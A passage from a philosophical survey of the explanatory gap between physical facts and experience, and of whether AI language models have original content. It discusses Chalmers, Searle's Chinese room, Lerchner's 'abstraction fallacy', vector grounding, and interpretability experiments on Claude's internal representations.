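*Blocking the A Priori Passage* makes a related objection. To infer facts about water from facts about particles, a reasoner needs principles that connect the two, and the paper argues that Chalmers and Jackson can't account for these principles without making their claim trivial. Chalmers and Jackson could reply that we judge Smith's case without stating any principle. That shows we can make such judgments, but it doesn't show that our ability to make them is independent of what we have learned about the world.

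The other main disagreement is about whether identities have explanations. Block and Stalnaker say they don't. A historian can explain why Mark Twain lived in Missouri, but it's odd to ask why Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens, since they are one man. If pain is a brain state, it may be equally odd to ask why the two occur together.

Chalmers and Jackson reply that we can still work out the identity from other facts. Someone who knew everything Clemens did, including publishing books under the name "Mark Twain", could deduce that he was Twain, and someone who knew everything DNA does in reproduction and development could deduce that genes are DNA. Nobody has shown how to deduce that pain is C-fibre firing. We would have to infer it from the two always occurring together, as we infer a basic law of nature. Chalmers and Jackson conclude that a physicalist who accepts such an identity has a simpler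 list of what exists than a dualist, but no better explanation of feelings.

In *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, Block argues that physicalists should model reduction on the discovery that light is electromagnetic radiation, rather than on finding whatever performs a function. Jaegwon Kim's account of genes takes the functional approach, in which we define a gene by its job of encoding and transmitting genetic information, discover that DNA does this job, and explain how. Two sleeping pills with different chemical structures both have some property that causes sleep, but this doesn't show that they are chemically similar. Block thinks that if two creatures feel the same, a physicalist must find a physical similarity that makes them feel the same. Scientists could look for such a similarity between us and Levine's hydraulic aliens, but they would still need a way to tell whether the aliens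 felt what we feel.

Papineau, in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, agrees that we would go on asking why pain accompanies C-fibre firing, though we don't ask why water accompanies H₂O. He thinks the question persists because we can't get rid of the intuition that feelings and brain states are different things, not because the identity needs an explanation. If so, there may be nothing for science to add. But Chalmers and Jackson could say that the intuition persists because nobody has answered the question. Both sides may be partly right, since an identity that we can't derive could still be true but would be unlike the other identities that scientists have discovered.

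### Sunburn, genes and pain ratings

Chalmers calls explaining experience the hard problem. He calls other problems easy, such as how people tell colours apart or report their thoughts, because finding a mechanism would solve them. In a 2010 book he gave several reasons for this distinction. Baetu (2023), in *The Problem of Hard and Easy Problems*, turns three of these reasons into tests and assesses them much like medical tests for a disease. A good test should classify consciousness as a hard problem, but not things that mechanisms can explain.

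The first test is whether we can define a phenomenon by its function, which for Chalmers means any causal role in producing behaviour. He thinks we can't define consciousness this way, but Baetu replies that the evidence doesn't settle this. People with blindsight, which results from brain damage, can often guess correctly about things they say they can't see, which may suggest that the task doesn't require experience. But they don't use this information unless an experimenter prompts them, and they bump into objects on their blind side, so experience may have a function.

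Baetu accepts neither inference. The brain damage could have removed both the experience and the ability without one loss causing the other. And if people can do a task without the experience, something else may have taken over its function, just as a second gene may take over when researchers delete the first.

The first test also identifies too much. Ultraviolet light inflames the skin, more blood flows to it, and it turns red. The redness itself very probably has no effects that matter to the body, so it has no function in Chalmers's sense. But the extra blood explains the redness, so a mechanism can explain something that has no function.

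Chalmers's second test is whether a question remains after we have explained the functions that accompany a phenomenon. Suppose someone accepts an account of how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but complains that it doesn't explain how DNA is a gene. Chalmers says this person has misunderstood the word "gene". But he says someone can accept an account of how a brain distinguishes and reports information, and complain that it doesn't explain experience, without misunderstanding the word "experience".

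Baetu objects that biologists don't use "gene" for everything that stores and transmits hereditary information. If they did, the word would also cover the RNA that an embryo gets from its mother, and an account of how DNA stores and transmits such information wouldn't explain how that RNA does. DNA also helps support the structure of chromosomes, and that role needs a separate explanation.

He thinks it would be fairer to compare consciousness with another phenomenon than with a word. In the 1960s, scientists could explain how cells regulate genes and make proteins, and immunologists had observed that these activities accompany sunburn. But they could still sensibly ask why the two went together. Later research on inflammation showed that the activities help cause the sunburn. So a question like this can remain open for a time and still have an ordinary answer.

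The third test concerns data. Chalmers says that mechanisms can explain what we observe about a system from outside, but not the first-person data of experience. Baetu compares two clinical scales. Patients rate their pain from 0 to 10, and clinicians rate inflamed skin by eye on a four-point scale that runs from no redness to violet and swollen. Both rely on their own experience, the patient's of pain and the clinician's of colour. We find out only afterwards that redness ratings generally agree with other people's ratings and with instruments, while pain ratings often don't. So the fact that data come from someone's experience doesn't show in advance whether a mechanism could explain what they describe.

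Baetu concludes that Chalmers has not identified any property of consciousness from which we could know, before doing the science, that no mechanism could explain it. He says that none of this proves that a mechanism can explain consciousness.

Chalmers could accept much of this. He already allows that experience may have an important function, but he thinks explaining the function would not fully explain the experience. He could also say that the question about sunburn stayed open only because scientists in the 1960s knew too little. The archangel could follow the ultraviolet light into the skin, predict the inflammation and the extra blood, and calculate which wavelengths the skin would reflect. The only things left to explain would be how the redness looks and how the burn feels, which are both experiences.

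This seems a good answer to the sunburn and gene examples, but it replaces the three tests with the archangel's. Baetu could reply that nobody has the archangel's knowledge. Chalmers relies on a judgement about what a complete science would leave unexplained. A similar judgement, that no general law would ever yield the properties of silver chloride, seemed reasonable in 1925.

### Limited minds and missing facts

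Someone can believe that humans will never explain why brain activity feels like anything and still not conclude that feelings are nonphysical. *Reductive explanation and the 'explanatory gap'* lists Levine and McGinn among the philosophers who accept a gap but deny that it implies dualism.

McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, borrows Noam Chomsky's distinction between problems, which human minds can solve, and mysteries, which they can't. Different species can perceive different properties of the world, and McGinn thinks each species is similarly limited in what it can understand. He believes that some natural property of the brain fully explains consciousness, but that humans can't form the concept of it. We learn about feelings through introspection, which doesn't show how they depend on the brain, and about the brain through the senses, which show us only things in space.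 McGinn doesn't think reasoning from either kind of evidence would lead us to the missing property.

If he is right, the gap is a kind of ignorance that human research can't remove. An archangel with concepts we lack could deduce the smell of ammonia from its structure, and would find nothing strange about it.

One reply to McGinn, *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), argues that we might be able to discover an explanation even if we could never find it intuitive. Physicists, for example, use quantum mechanics to make very accurate predictions, although many of them can't picture what it describes. McGinn's view is also hard to test, because we would expect a long history of failure whether the explanation was beyond us or just very difficult to find, as the explanation of chemical bonding was.

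Daniel Stoljar's *Ignorance and Imagination* (2006) suggests that we are missing facts, which we may or may not be able to discover. He imagines slugs that live on a mosaic of two kinds of tile, triangles and slices of a circle. The slugs can detect triangles and whole circles, but not the slices. Nothing they know about triangles explains the circles, so they might conclude that circles are fundamental to their world, even though every circle is made of slices.

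Stoljar thinks we may be in the same position as the slugs, ignorant of facts that are not themselves about experience but would explain it. When we imagine someone who knows everything physical about a brain and still can't explain why it hurts, we may be imagining someone who knows only the kinds of facts we know. Stoljar cites the precedent of Broad, who was wrong about chemistry partly because he didn't know quantum mechanics.

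Chalmers would reply that future discoveries in physics won't help, because any physical theory describes structure and how it changes, and facts about structure and change let us deduce only more facts of the same kind. Stoljar can answer that the missing facts may be of some other kind. This is reasonable, but it gives scientists very little idea of what to look for.

### Four questions for the archangel

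The archangel can also help show whether computation, function and content involve the same kind of gap as feeling. He could predict every voltage in the two-voltage gate, but to tell whether it is an AND gate or an OR gate, he would also need to know how its users label the voltages. If nobody uses it, the question may have no answer until we choose a labelling, as with Frege's pile of cards, and the lack of an answer isn't ignorance of either kind. Someone who thinks that having a mind depends on performing a particular computation therefore needs a better theory of computation rather than more facts about the gate.

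The archangel could deduce a heart's selected function from the history of earlier hearts. To work out its causal-role function, he would need to know which capacity of the body we want to explain. Biologists often don't know enough about the past to say why a trait spread, but this is ordinary ignorance.

Sometimes a word's meaning may be unclear. Chalmers and Jackson discuss the word "rheumatism", which people came to use for a set of symptoms after scientists discovered that several diseases caused them. People could just as reasonably have used it for the most common of those diseases. Choosing between the two uses didn't require any further discovery about the patients. Similarly, settling some disputes about a trait's function may only require choosing how to use the word "function".

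Semantic content is harder to classify. Even the archangel's knowledge of a toad and its ancestors might not settle whether the toad's state means "food" or "worm-like". Perhaps we could choose either, as with "rheumatism", or perhaps the state has no content that definite. It is harder to believe that we could choose whether Ann means plus or quus.

Chalmers and Jackson believe that P, Q, T and I together settle what people think, but they don't argue for this in the paper, and their case about water doesn't need it. They also allow that moral truths might not follow from the four. If someone who means plus is thereby obliged to say 125, as some philosophers think, then facts about meaning might not follow either, for a similar reason. That gap would differ from the one about smell because it would concern what Ann ought to say, not what anything feels like. But if consciousness explains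 content, as integrated information theory seems to imply, then a special gap about feeling would also affect content.

Feeling is the strongest candidate for something that physical knowledge could never fully explain, though some questions about it may still be answerable. Suppose the archangel already knew that injured animals feel something, and knew what pain and pleasure are like. If Farkas is right that pain is suited to protecting the body, the archangel would have good reason to expect injured animals to feel pain rather than pleasure. Similarly, if he knew what red and yellow look like, he might work out from how the brain processes colours that orange looks somewhere between them.

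In both cases, he starts with some knowledge of experience. If he had only the physical facts, he would have to deduce that the animals feel anything at all, and it's hard to see how he could. This is a good reason to take the gap seriously, but it depends on whether we, who know little about brains, can tell what someone who knew everything about them could not work out.

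## Whether artificial systems have content of their own

A chatbot can write that ammonia has a sharp smell, though as far as anyone knows it has never smelled anything. The sentence has at least derived content, as a road sign does, because readers understand it. The chatbot has original content only if some of its own states would be about ammonia, and could be wrong about it, even if no one interpreted them. Whether it also has experiences is a separate question. The best-known argument that machines mean nothing is about understanding, which may involve both original content and experience.

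### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined himself in a locked room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He uses the rulebook to choose which characters to send back, going only by their shapes, and his answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. He still understands no Chinese, and since he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, he concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

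One reply is that Searle is only part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors. He argued that the whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese.

Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, agrees with the critics that a conclusion about the person handling the symbols doesn't establish one about the system. He takes the main argument to be simpler: manipulating symbols by their form is not enough to give a system meaning, and a computer does nothing else, so it will not acquire meaning. Millikan and Shea could accept the first premise, because they think content depends on history and use as well as on present processing. They would question the second, because a computer can also have a history and a use.

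Some of Searle's critics suggested putting the program in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols would have causal links to the world. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend Searle's answer to this "robot reply". He said that its proponents implicitly give up the claim that thinking is only symbol manipulation, and that the camera just supplies more symbols. If some of the characters reaching Searle came from a camera, and some of those he sent out moved the robot's legs, he would still be following the same rules and would understand no more than before.

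This answer shows that Searle would not understand the characters, but it doesn't show that the characters would lack content. A cell in a toad's brain presumably doesn't understand its own firing either, yet Millikan and Neander think the firing has content. Suppose one character comes in whenever there is a step ahead, and the rulebook then makes the robot lift its foot. If the robot learned that rule because it fell over without it, the character might mean "step" even though Searle doesn't know what it means.

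In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that interaction solves Searle's problem and doesn't require a body. Their example is a language model that has to earn a certain sum on the internet in a fixed time. It could sell code fixes and data processing, compare what each brings in, and do more of whatever pays best. Its bank balance depends on what buyers do and changes how the system behaves next, so a theory of selected function could apply, even though Searle would say that the balance is one more string of characters.

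### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, offers a newer argument against conscious programs. Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Voltages in a chip change continuously. They may settle near stable values, such as 0 and 5 volts, but this is just a physical fact about the chip.
2. For 4.9 and 5.1 volts to count as the same symbol, someone must assign ranges of voltage to a finite set of symbols. Lerchner calls this step "alphabetization" and whoever does it a "mapmaker".
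3. The mapmaker needs concepts for the symbols to stand for, and concepts come from experience. A person gets the concept of red by finding what many experiences of red have in common.
4. So computation depends on experience, and a theory on which computation produces experience has the order backwards.
5. Running a program, however complicated, therefore can't produce an experiencing subject.

Lerchner allows that a machine with the right physical constitution might be conscious, but argues that its program would not be the reason. He compares a program that simulates a brain to one that simulates photosynthesis, which can model every step without making any glucose.

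To support the second step, he imagines a device that goes through a fixed series of voltages. The series is a melody under one key, the same melody backwards under another, and a stream of stock-market prices under a third. This combines the problem of the AND/OR gate with that of Putnam's rock. Like the rock, the device goes through only one series of states, so the example doesn't show what the device would do if someone changed one of them.

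### Something at stake

Mechanistic accounts of computation, such as Piccinini's, are meant to work without an observer who maps physical states onto computational ones. Bishop and Nasuto argue that they fail, because the mechanism of a gate is the same whether we call it AND or OR. They say evolution doesn't determine which computation a brain performs either, because it selects mechanisms for what they do, and several computational descriptions fit the same mechanism.

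Bishop and Nasuto think consciousness depends on metabolism. A living cell continually rebuilds the parts that keep it going, so it has something to lose. Hunger matters to a mouse because the mouse will die if it doesn't eat. An ordinary robot may head for its charger when the battery is low, but engineers made its parts and gave it that goal, and they think nothing is at stake for the robot.

Bishop and Nasuto don't think adding living tissue would be enough to give an artificial system content of its own. Nasuto and colleagues grew rat neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a mobile robot. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent back commands, but the system showed no sign of agency or understanding. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that it lacked the organization of a whole organism. They may be right, but the neurons also lacked the size and wiring of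 a rat's brain, so the experiment can't show which of these differences explains the result.

Bishop and Nasuto also appeal to work by the biologist Robert Rosen and his student Aloisius Louie. In a living thing, they say, the activity of the whole produces and maintains every part. Louie proved that a system either has this kind of closure completely or not at all, so adding parts to a machine would not gradually bring it closer. But his proof can't show that consciousness requires closure. The reason to think it does is that the conscious creatures we know are alive, but they also have many other things in common.

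Bishop and Nasuto also adopt Mark Bickhard's view that a representation is correct if acting on it helps to keep the system going, and incorrect if it doesn't. On this view, a program with no life to maintain would have no standard of its own to meet. But acting on a false belief can also save a life. A hiker who wrongly thinks there is a bear ahead may turn back and so avoid a rockfall. Millikan and Shea can still call her belief false, because they look at what explained past success, not at the result on one occasion. Shea also counts success in learning from feedback, which a machine might have without being alive.

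### The lift comes anyway

A natural objection to the claim that computation needs an interpreter is that the process has the same effects without one. For example, a lift's controller stops the lift at the fourth floor whether or not anyone thinks of its voltages as numbers.

Lerchner can accept the example. He says that a gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and would switch in the same way if the symbol referred to nothing. The lift example shows that the mechanism doesn't depend on an interpreter, but we still need a reason to say that the computation is part of the mechanism and not just a description of it.

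Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, try to supply one by separating three choices that go into describing a system:

- **Labels:** whether to call a high voltage "1" or "0", or a series of voltages a melody.
- **Boundaries and variables:** what belongs to the system, what to measure, and which changes to test.
- **Grain:** how finely to divide the system's states.

They agree with Lerchner that labels depend on an observer. Unlike the choice of label, though, the other choices, such as which voltages to group as one state, can lead to false predictions. An engineer who groups 2 volts with 5, for example, may predict that the next gate will switch when it won't. Identifying a state by what happens when we change it is therefore different from naming it.

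This is a good but conditional answer to the second step of Lerchner's argument. Ma and Kanai accept that scientists must choose the boundaries and variables. The system's own causal organization determines the best grain only after those choices are made and a criterion for "best" is given. Different theories of consciousness may use different criteria.

Replying to an earlier version of Kanai's view, Bishop and Nasuto object that "the right causal organization" is an abstract type, so someone must still decide which systems belong to it. The same objection would apply to metabolism and to weighing a kilogram, which are also abstract types, yet some stones weighed a kilogram before anyone had the concept. Bishop and Nasuto make a better point that two systems could share a causal organization while only one of them had anything at stake. But Ma and Kanai could agree and ask why that difference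 should matter to experience.

Ron Chrisley makes a more modest objection, that computation might be one part of what makes a system conscious even if it isn't enough by itself. He compares it to a McLaren, which can't win a Grand Prix without a driver and a pit crew but can be an essential part of a winning team. Bishop and Nasuto reply that the physical car, not the description "McLaren", helps to win the race. Their reply works only if computation is nothing more than a description, which Ma and Kanai deny.

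In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, Egan answers a similar charge of confusing the map with the territory. The colours on a map may show the height of the land or political boundaries, or they may just make the map easier to read. A computational model is true if the system has the properties the model attributes to it, and we have to work out which properties those are. In *Against computational perspectivalism*, Coelho Mollo also rejects the view that computation depends on an observer's perspective, and prefers mechanistic accounts that appeal to functions.

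None of these replies shows that a chatbot is conscious. Ma and Kanai point out that in a standard transformer, the kind of network behind most chatbots, internal activity is short-lived. The system mainly retains the text so far, any external memory, and the network's fixed weights. They conclude that, however complex each step is, such a system does not maintain from one session to the next the continuing organization they require. They also think the glucose example leaves the question open, because making glucose requires particular chemistry, but it is disputed whether experience does.

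### Thinking about red without seeing it

Even if Lerchner is right that a program can't produce experience, a machine's states could still be about something. He accepts that sensors and limbs can connect a robot's symbols to things outside it, and that this solves the part of the problem that concerns reference. But he denies that the robot has concepts. A program may group pictures of red things together, but he says the group is only a dense region in a mathematical space unless the system has experienced red.

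People blind from birth are a difficulty for this view. They can know that blood is red and that red is more like orange than like green. They can also believe, falsely, that a certain flower is red. They don't know what red looks like, but their beliefs still seem to be about red. Lerchner could reply that they build the concept from other experiences, such as conversations. This is a fair reply, but it gives up the idea that a concept of red must come from experiences of red. He would then need another reason to think that concepts require any experience at all.

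Lerchner's point about causes also applies to brains. A gate switches because of its voltage, not because of what the voltage means, but many of a neuron's channels also open because of voltage. Lerchner would say that in a brain the concept is itself a physical state, so it can have physical effects. Someone who thinks content comes from history can say much the same about a chip, since the state that carries the content is physical and has physical effects.

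Historical theories imply that the program alone doesn't determine content. A trained language model is a long list of numbers, its weights. Suppose a random process happened to produce exactly the same list. The two models would give the same answers, but on Shea's theory the accidental one would have no content at first, like Swampman. An ordinary copy of the trained model is different, because it exists as a result of the original's training. So we could agree with Searle and Lerchner that no program is sufficient for a mind and still think that trained networks have content.

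### A dictionary with no way out

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition would lead only to more characters. He used the term "symbol grounding problem" for the problem of how symbols could get meaning from anything other than more symbols.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models raise a similar problem. A model represents each word or part of a word as a vector, a list of numbers. Training on a vast amount of text adjusts the model's weights so that it assigns a higher probability to the actual next word. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "Tuesday". This makes the vectors less arbitrary than Harnad's characters, but a pattern among words doesn't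 by itself connect the word "cat" to any cat.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people mean by "grounding":

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation to |
|---|---|
| Referential | The thing it is about |
| Sensorimotor | Perception and action |
| Relational | Other representations |
| Communicative | What speakers and listeners share |
| Epistemic | A store of knowledge |

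"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that the problem is about referential grounding, and that a body or a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for such grounding. A network trained on captioned pictures, for example, might learn only which pictures go with which words.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's solution, like Dretske's and Shea's theories, relies on information and a suitable history. Text carries information about cats because people who write about cats have usually had some contact with them. A model's states can carry some of that information too. For a state to have content, the model's history must also give it the function of carrying the information. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a later stage of training, which uses human feedback, can give it that function. People compare the model's answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. If people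 prefer true answers, the model is learning from a standard that depends on the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects that this leaves it unclear what referential grounding achieves. It would at least let a state be false without anyone interpreting it, which original content requires. A toad's state might have original content even if the toad understands nothing.

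Another worry is that any content produced by training may come from the engineers, since they choose the goal. Müller raises a similar problem for robots built by Luc Steels, which develop shared symbols for the objects around them. The programmers made successful communication the goal, and Müller asks for whom it is a success. He thinks meaning requires goals, because without them nothing would count as using a symbol wrongly.

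Someone who trains a pigeon decides which pecks to reward, but what the pigeon sees doesn't depend on the trainer's interpretation. Similarly, engineers choose what a language model's training rewards, but they don't assign a job to each internal state and often can't tell what job a state has. This is a good reason to deny that the content of those states is simply borrowed from people. The comparison is imperfect, because the pigeon wanted food before anyone trained it, and it is unclear whether a language model wants anything.

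Müller suggests dividing the grounding problem in two, as Chalmers did with consciousness. The easy problem is to explain and reproduce the behaviour and function of meaning in artificial systems. The hard problem is to explain how physics gives rise to meaning, which he thinks includes explaining the experience of understanding. He recommends working on the easy one. However, this division leaves out the possibility that a state might really be true or false, and not just contribute to suitable behaviour, without any experience of understanding.

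### Next words, text or the world

If training gives a model's states functions, we still have to ask what those states are about. Suppose a model is reading a text that mentions the capital of Australia. The capital is Canberra, but many people think it is Sydney. An internal state makes the model favour one of the two names:

| The state favours | The text continues | If the state is about the next word | If the state is about Australia |
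|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Correct | Correct |
| Sydney | Sydney | Correct | False |
| Canberra | Sydney | False | Correct |

When a model learns only to predict text, the second row is a success and the third is a failure. A common measure of its error is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. If that word is "Sydney" and the model gave it a probability of 1/8, the error is 3 bits. Training that raised this probability to 1/2 would cut the error to 1 bit, although Sydney is the wrong answer.

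This favours the view that the state is about the next word, or perhaps about the text more broadly. To predict well, a model may need to track, for example, whether a writer is careless about geography. Someone who thinks the state is about the world could reply that writers usually put "Canberra" because it is the capital, so facts about Australia help explain why the model's predictions succeed.

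The disagreement resembles the one about toads, but the case that the content concerns what the text describes, rather than just the text, is weaker for language models. A toad that catches cardboard goes hungry, so its ancestors needed to catch food, not just worm-like shapes. Training a model to predict text penalizes it only for wrong predictions, whether or not the text is true.

Human feedback can change this, because a person who checks the answer will mark "Sydney" as wrong. But a person who shares the mistake will reward it. The state could therefore be about what raters will approve of rather than about the world. Training on results that don't depend on approval makes a stronger case for content about the world. If a model learns to write programs by running them, a program that crashes is a failure whatever anyone thinks of it. States that help avoid crashes might then be about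 what the program will do. Coelho Mollo and Millière also accept that some models may achieve grounding in limited domains without human feedback.

### From answers to beliefs

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that systems such as ChatGPT are cognitive agents, with beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They think we should start with ordinary observations of what the models do, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. They then reason that answering a question suggests knowing the answer, knowing something involves believing it, and acting involves intending. They deliberately leave consciousness out of the argument.

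Cappelen and Dever reject the objection that a model is "just" predicting words, since a low-level description of a system doesn't rule out a higher-level one. People think, for example, even though their brains can also be described as cells sending signals. Models invent facts and make mistakes in reasoning, but Cappelen and Dever point out that people do too. To the objection that models lack grounding or a body, they reply either that models have what is supposedly missing or that thinking doesn't require it.

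Their argument depends on taking the first observations literally. A parking machine "asks" for a registration number, and nobody infers that it wants to know. Bennett's test gives a reason to treat a chatbot differently. If we say that a chatbot knows a shop closes at six, we can expect it to give the closing time in French, work out at half past four how long is left, and advise against a visit at seven. The description picks out a pattern that would be hard to find in a list of the chip's voltages, just as saying that an animal wants food picks out a pattern that would be hard to find in a list of its physical states.

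This makes it reasonable to say that chatbots know things, at least for the purpose of predicting what they will write. It is weaker evidence that they have original content, because a description can be useful even when it is unclear what makes it true. Cappelen and Dever could reply that we attribute beliefs to other people on the same kind of evidence. But we also know that other people learned about shops by visiting them, and whether a model's different history matters is part of the dispute.

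### Swapping Texas for California

Researchers can study a language model's internal activity as well as its answers. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark recorded this activity as models read the names of places, and trained a linear function to predict each place's latitude and longitude from it. For the largest model they tested, the function explained about 91% of the variation in the positions of places not used to train it.

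This kind of decoding shows that information about location is present in the activity. Because the map was linear, it could not have produced the answers on its own, as Sutter and colleagues' most complex maps could. But Gurnee and Tegmark supplied the coordinates and trained the map, so its success doesn't show that the model uses the information. The same doubt arose about the computer that reconstructed faces from the activity of monkeys' brain cells.

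To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change its activity. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They broke the activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku into components, many of which respond to a recognizable topic. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, components associated with Texas became active, and it answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed those components and activated ones associated with California instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

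They also studied how the model writes rhymes. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Components for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, and when the researchers suppressed them, the line ended in "habit". They then substituted a different planned word in a sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the line with that word about 70% of the time.

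These experiments show that the components help cause the answers, roughly as their labels suggest, which a decoder alone could not show. The rhyming case also gives quite good evidence of a state about a word the model hasn't written yet, because the rhyme depends on the sound of "rabbit" rather than on the animal. The Texas case is harder to interpret. Sacramento is the capital of California, but "Sacramento" is also the word that usually follows "the capital of California is", so the swap would have the same result whether the components were about the places or about how people write about them.

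Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could report changes to their internal activity. He recorded the activity that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 control trials with nothing added, it never claimed to notice an injected thought.

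In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If he had also added the activity for "bread" earlier, the model tended to accept the word as intended. So the model's report depended partly on its earlier internal state, not just on the text it could read. This gives the state a further use inside the model and makes the researchers' label for it less arbitrary. The experiment doesn't show that the model felt anything, and with a success rate of 20%, the model's reports often miss what is there.

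By 2026 Anthropic also had tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. A sentence such as "the model is thinking of Texas" is easier to understand than a list of components, but a tool that writes fluently might produce it from the subject of the conversation rather than from the activity. Researchers could check this by changing the activity and seeing whether the translation and the model's answer both change as expected. Even an accurate translation wouldn't settle whether the activity translated by the English word "Texas" represents a place or a pattern in text.

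The example of Australia suggests a sharper experiment. Suppose researchers found one state that tracked what a careless writer would say and another that tracked the correct answer. They could change only the second and see whether the model answered a direct question differently while still predicting that the careless writer would put "Sydney". If so, the model would be tracking the two separately. But the second state might be about Australia or about what careful writers say about Australia. Since what careful writers say is nearly always correct, we would have to ask which of the two explains why training kept the state, and Millikan and Neander would probably still disagree about how to answer.
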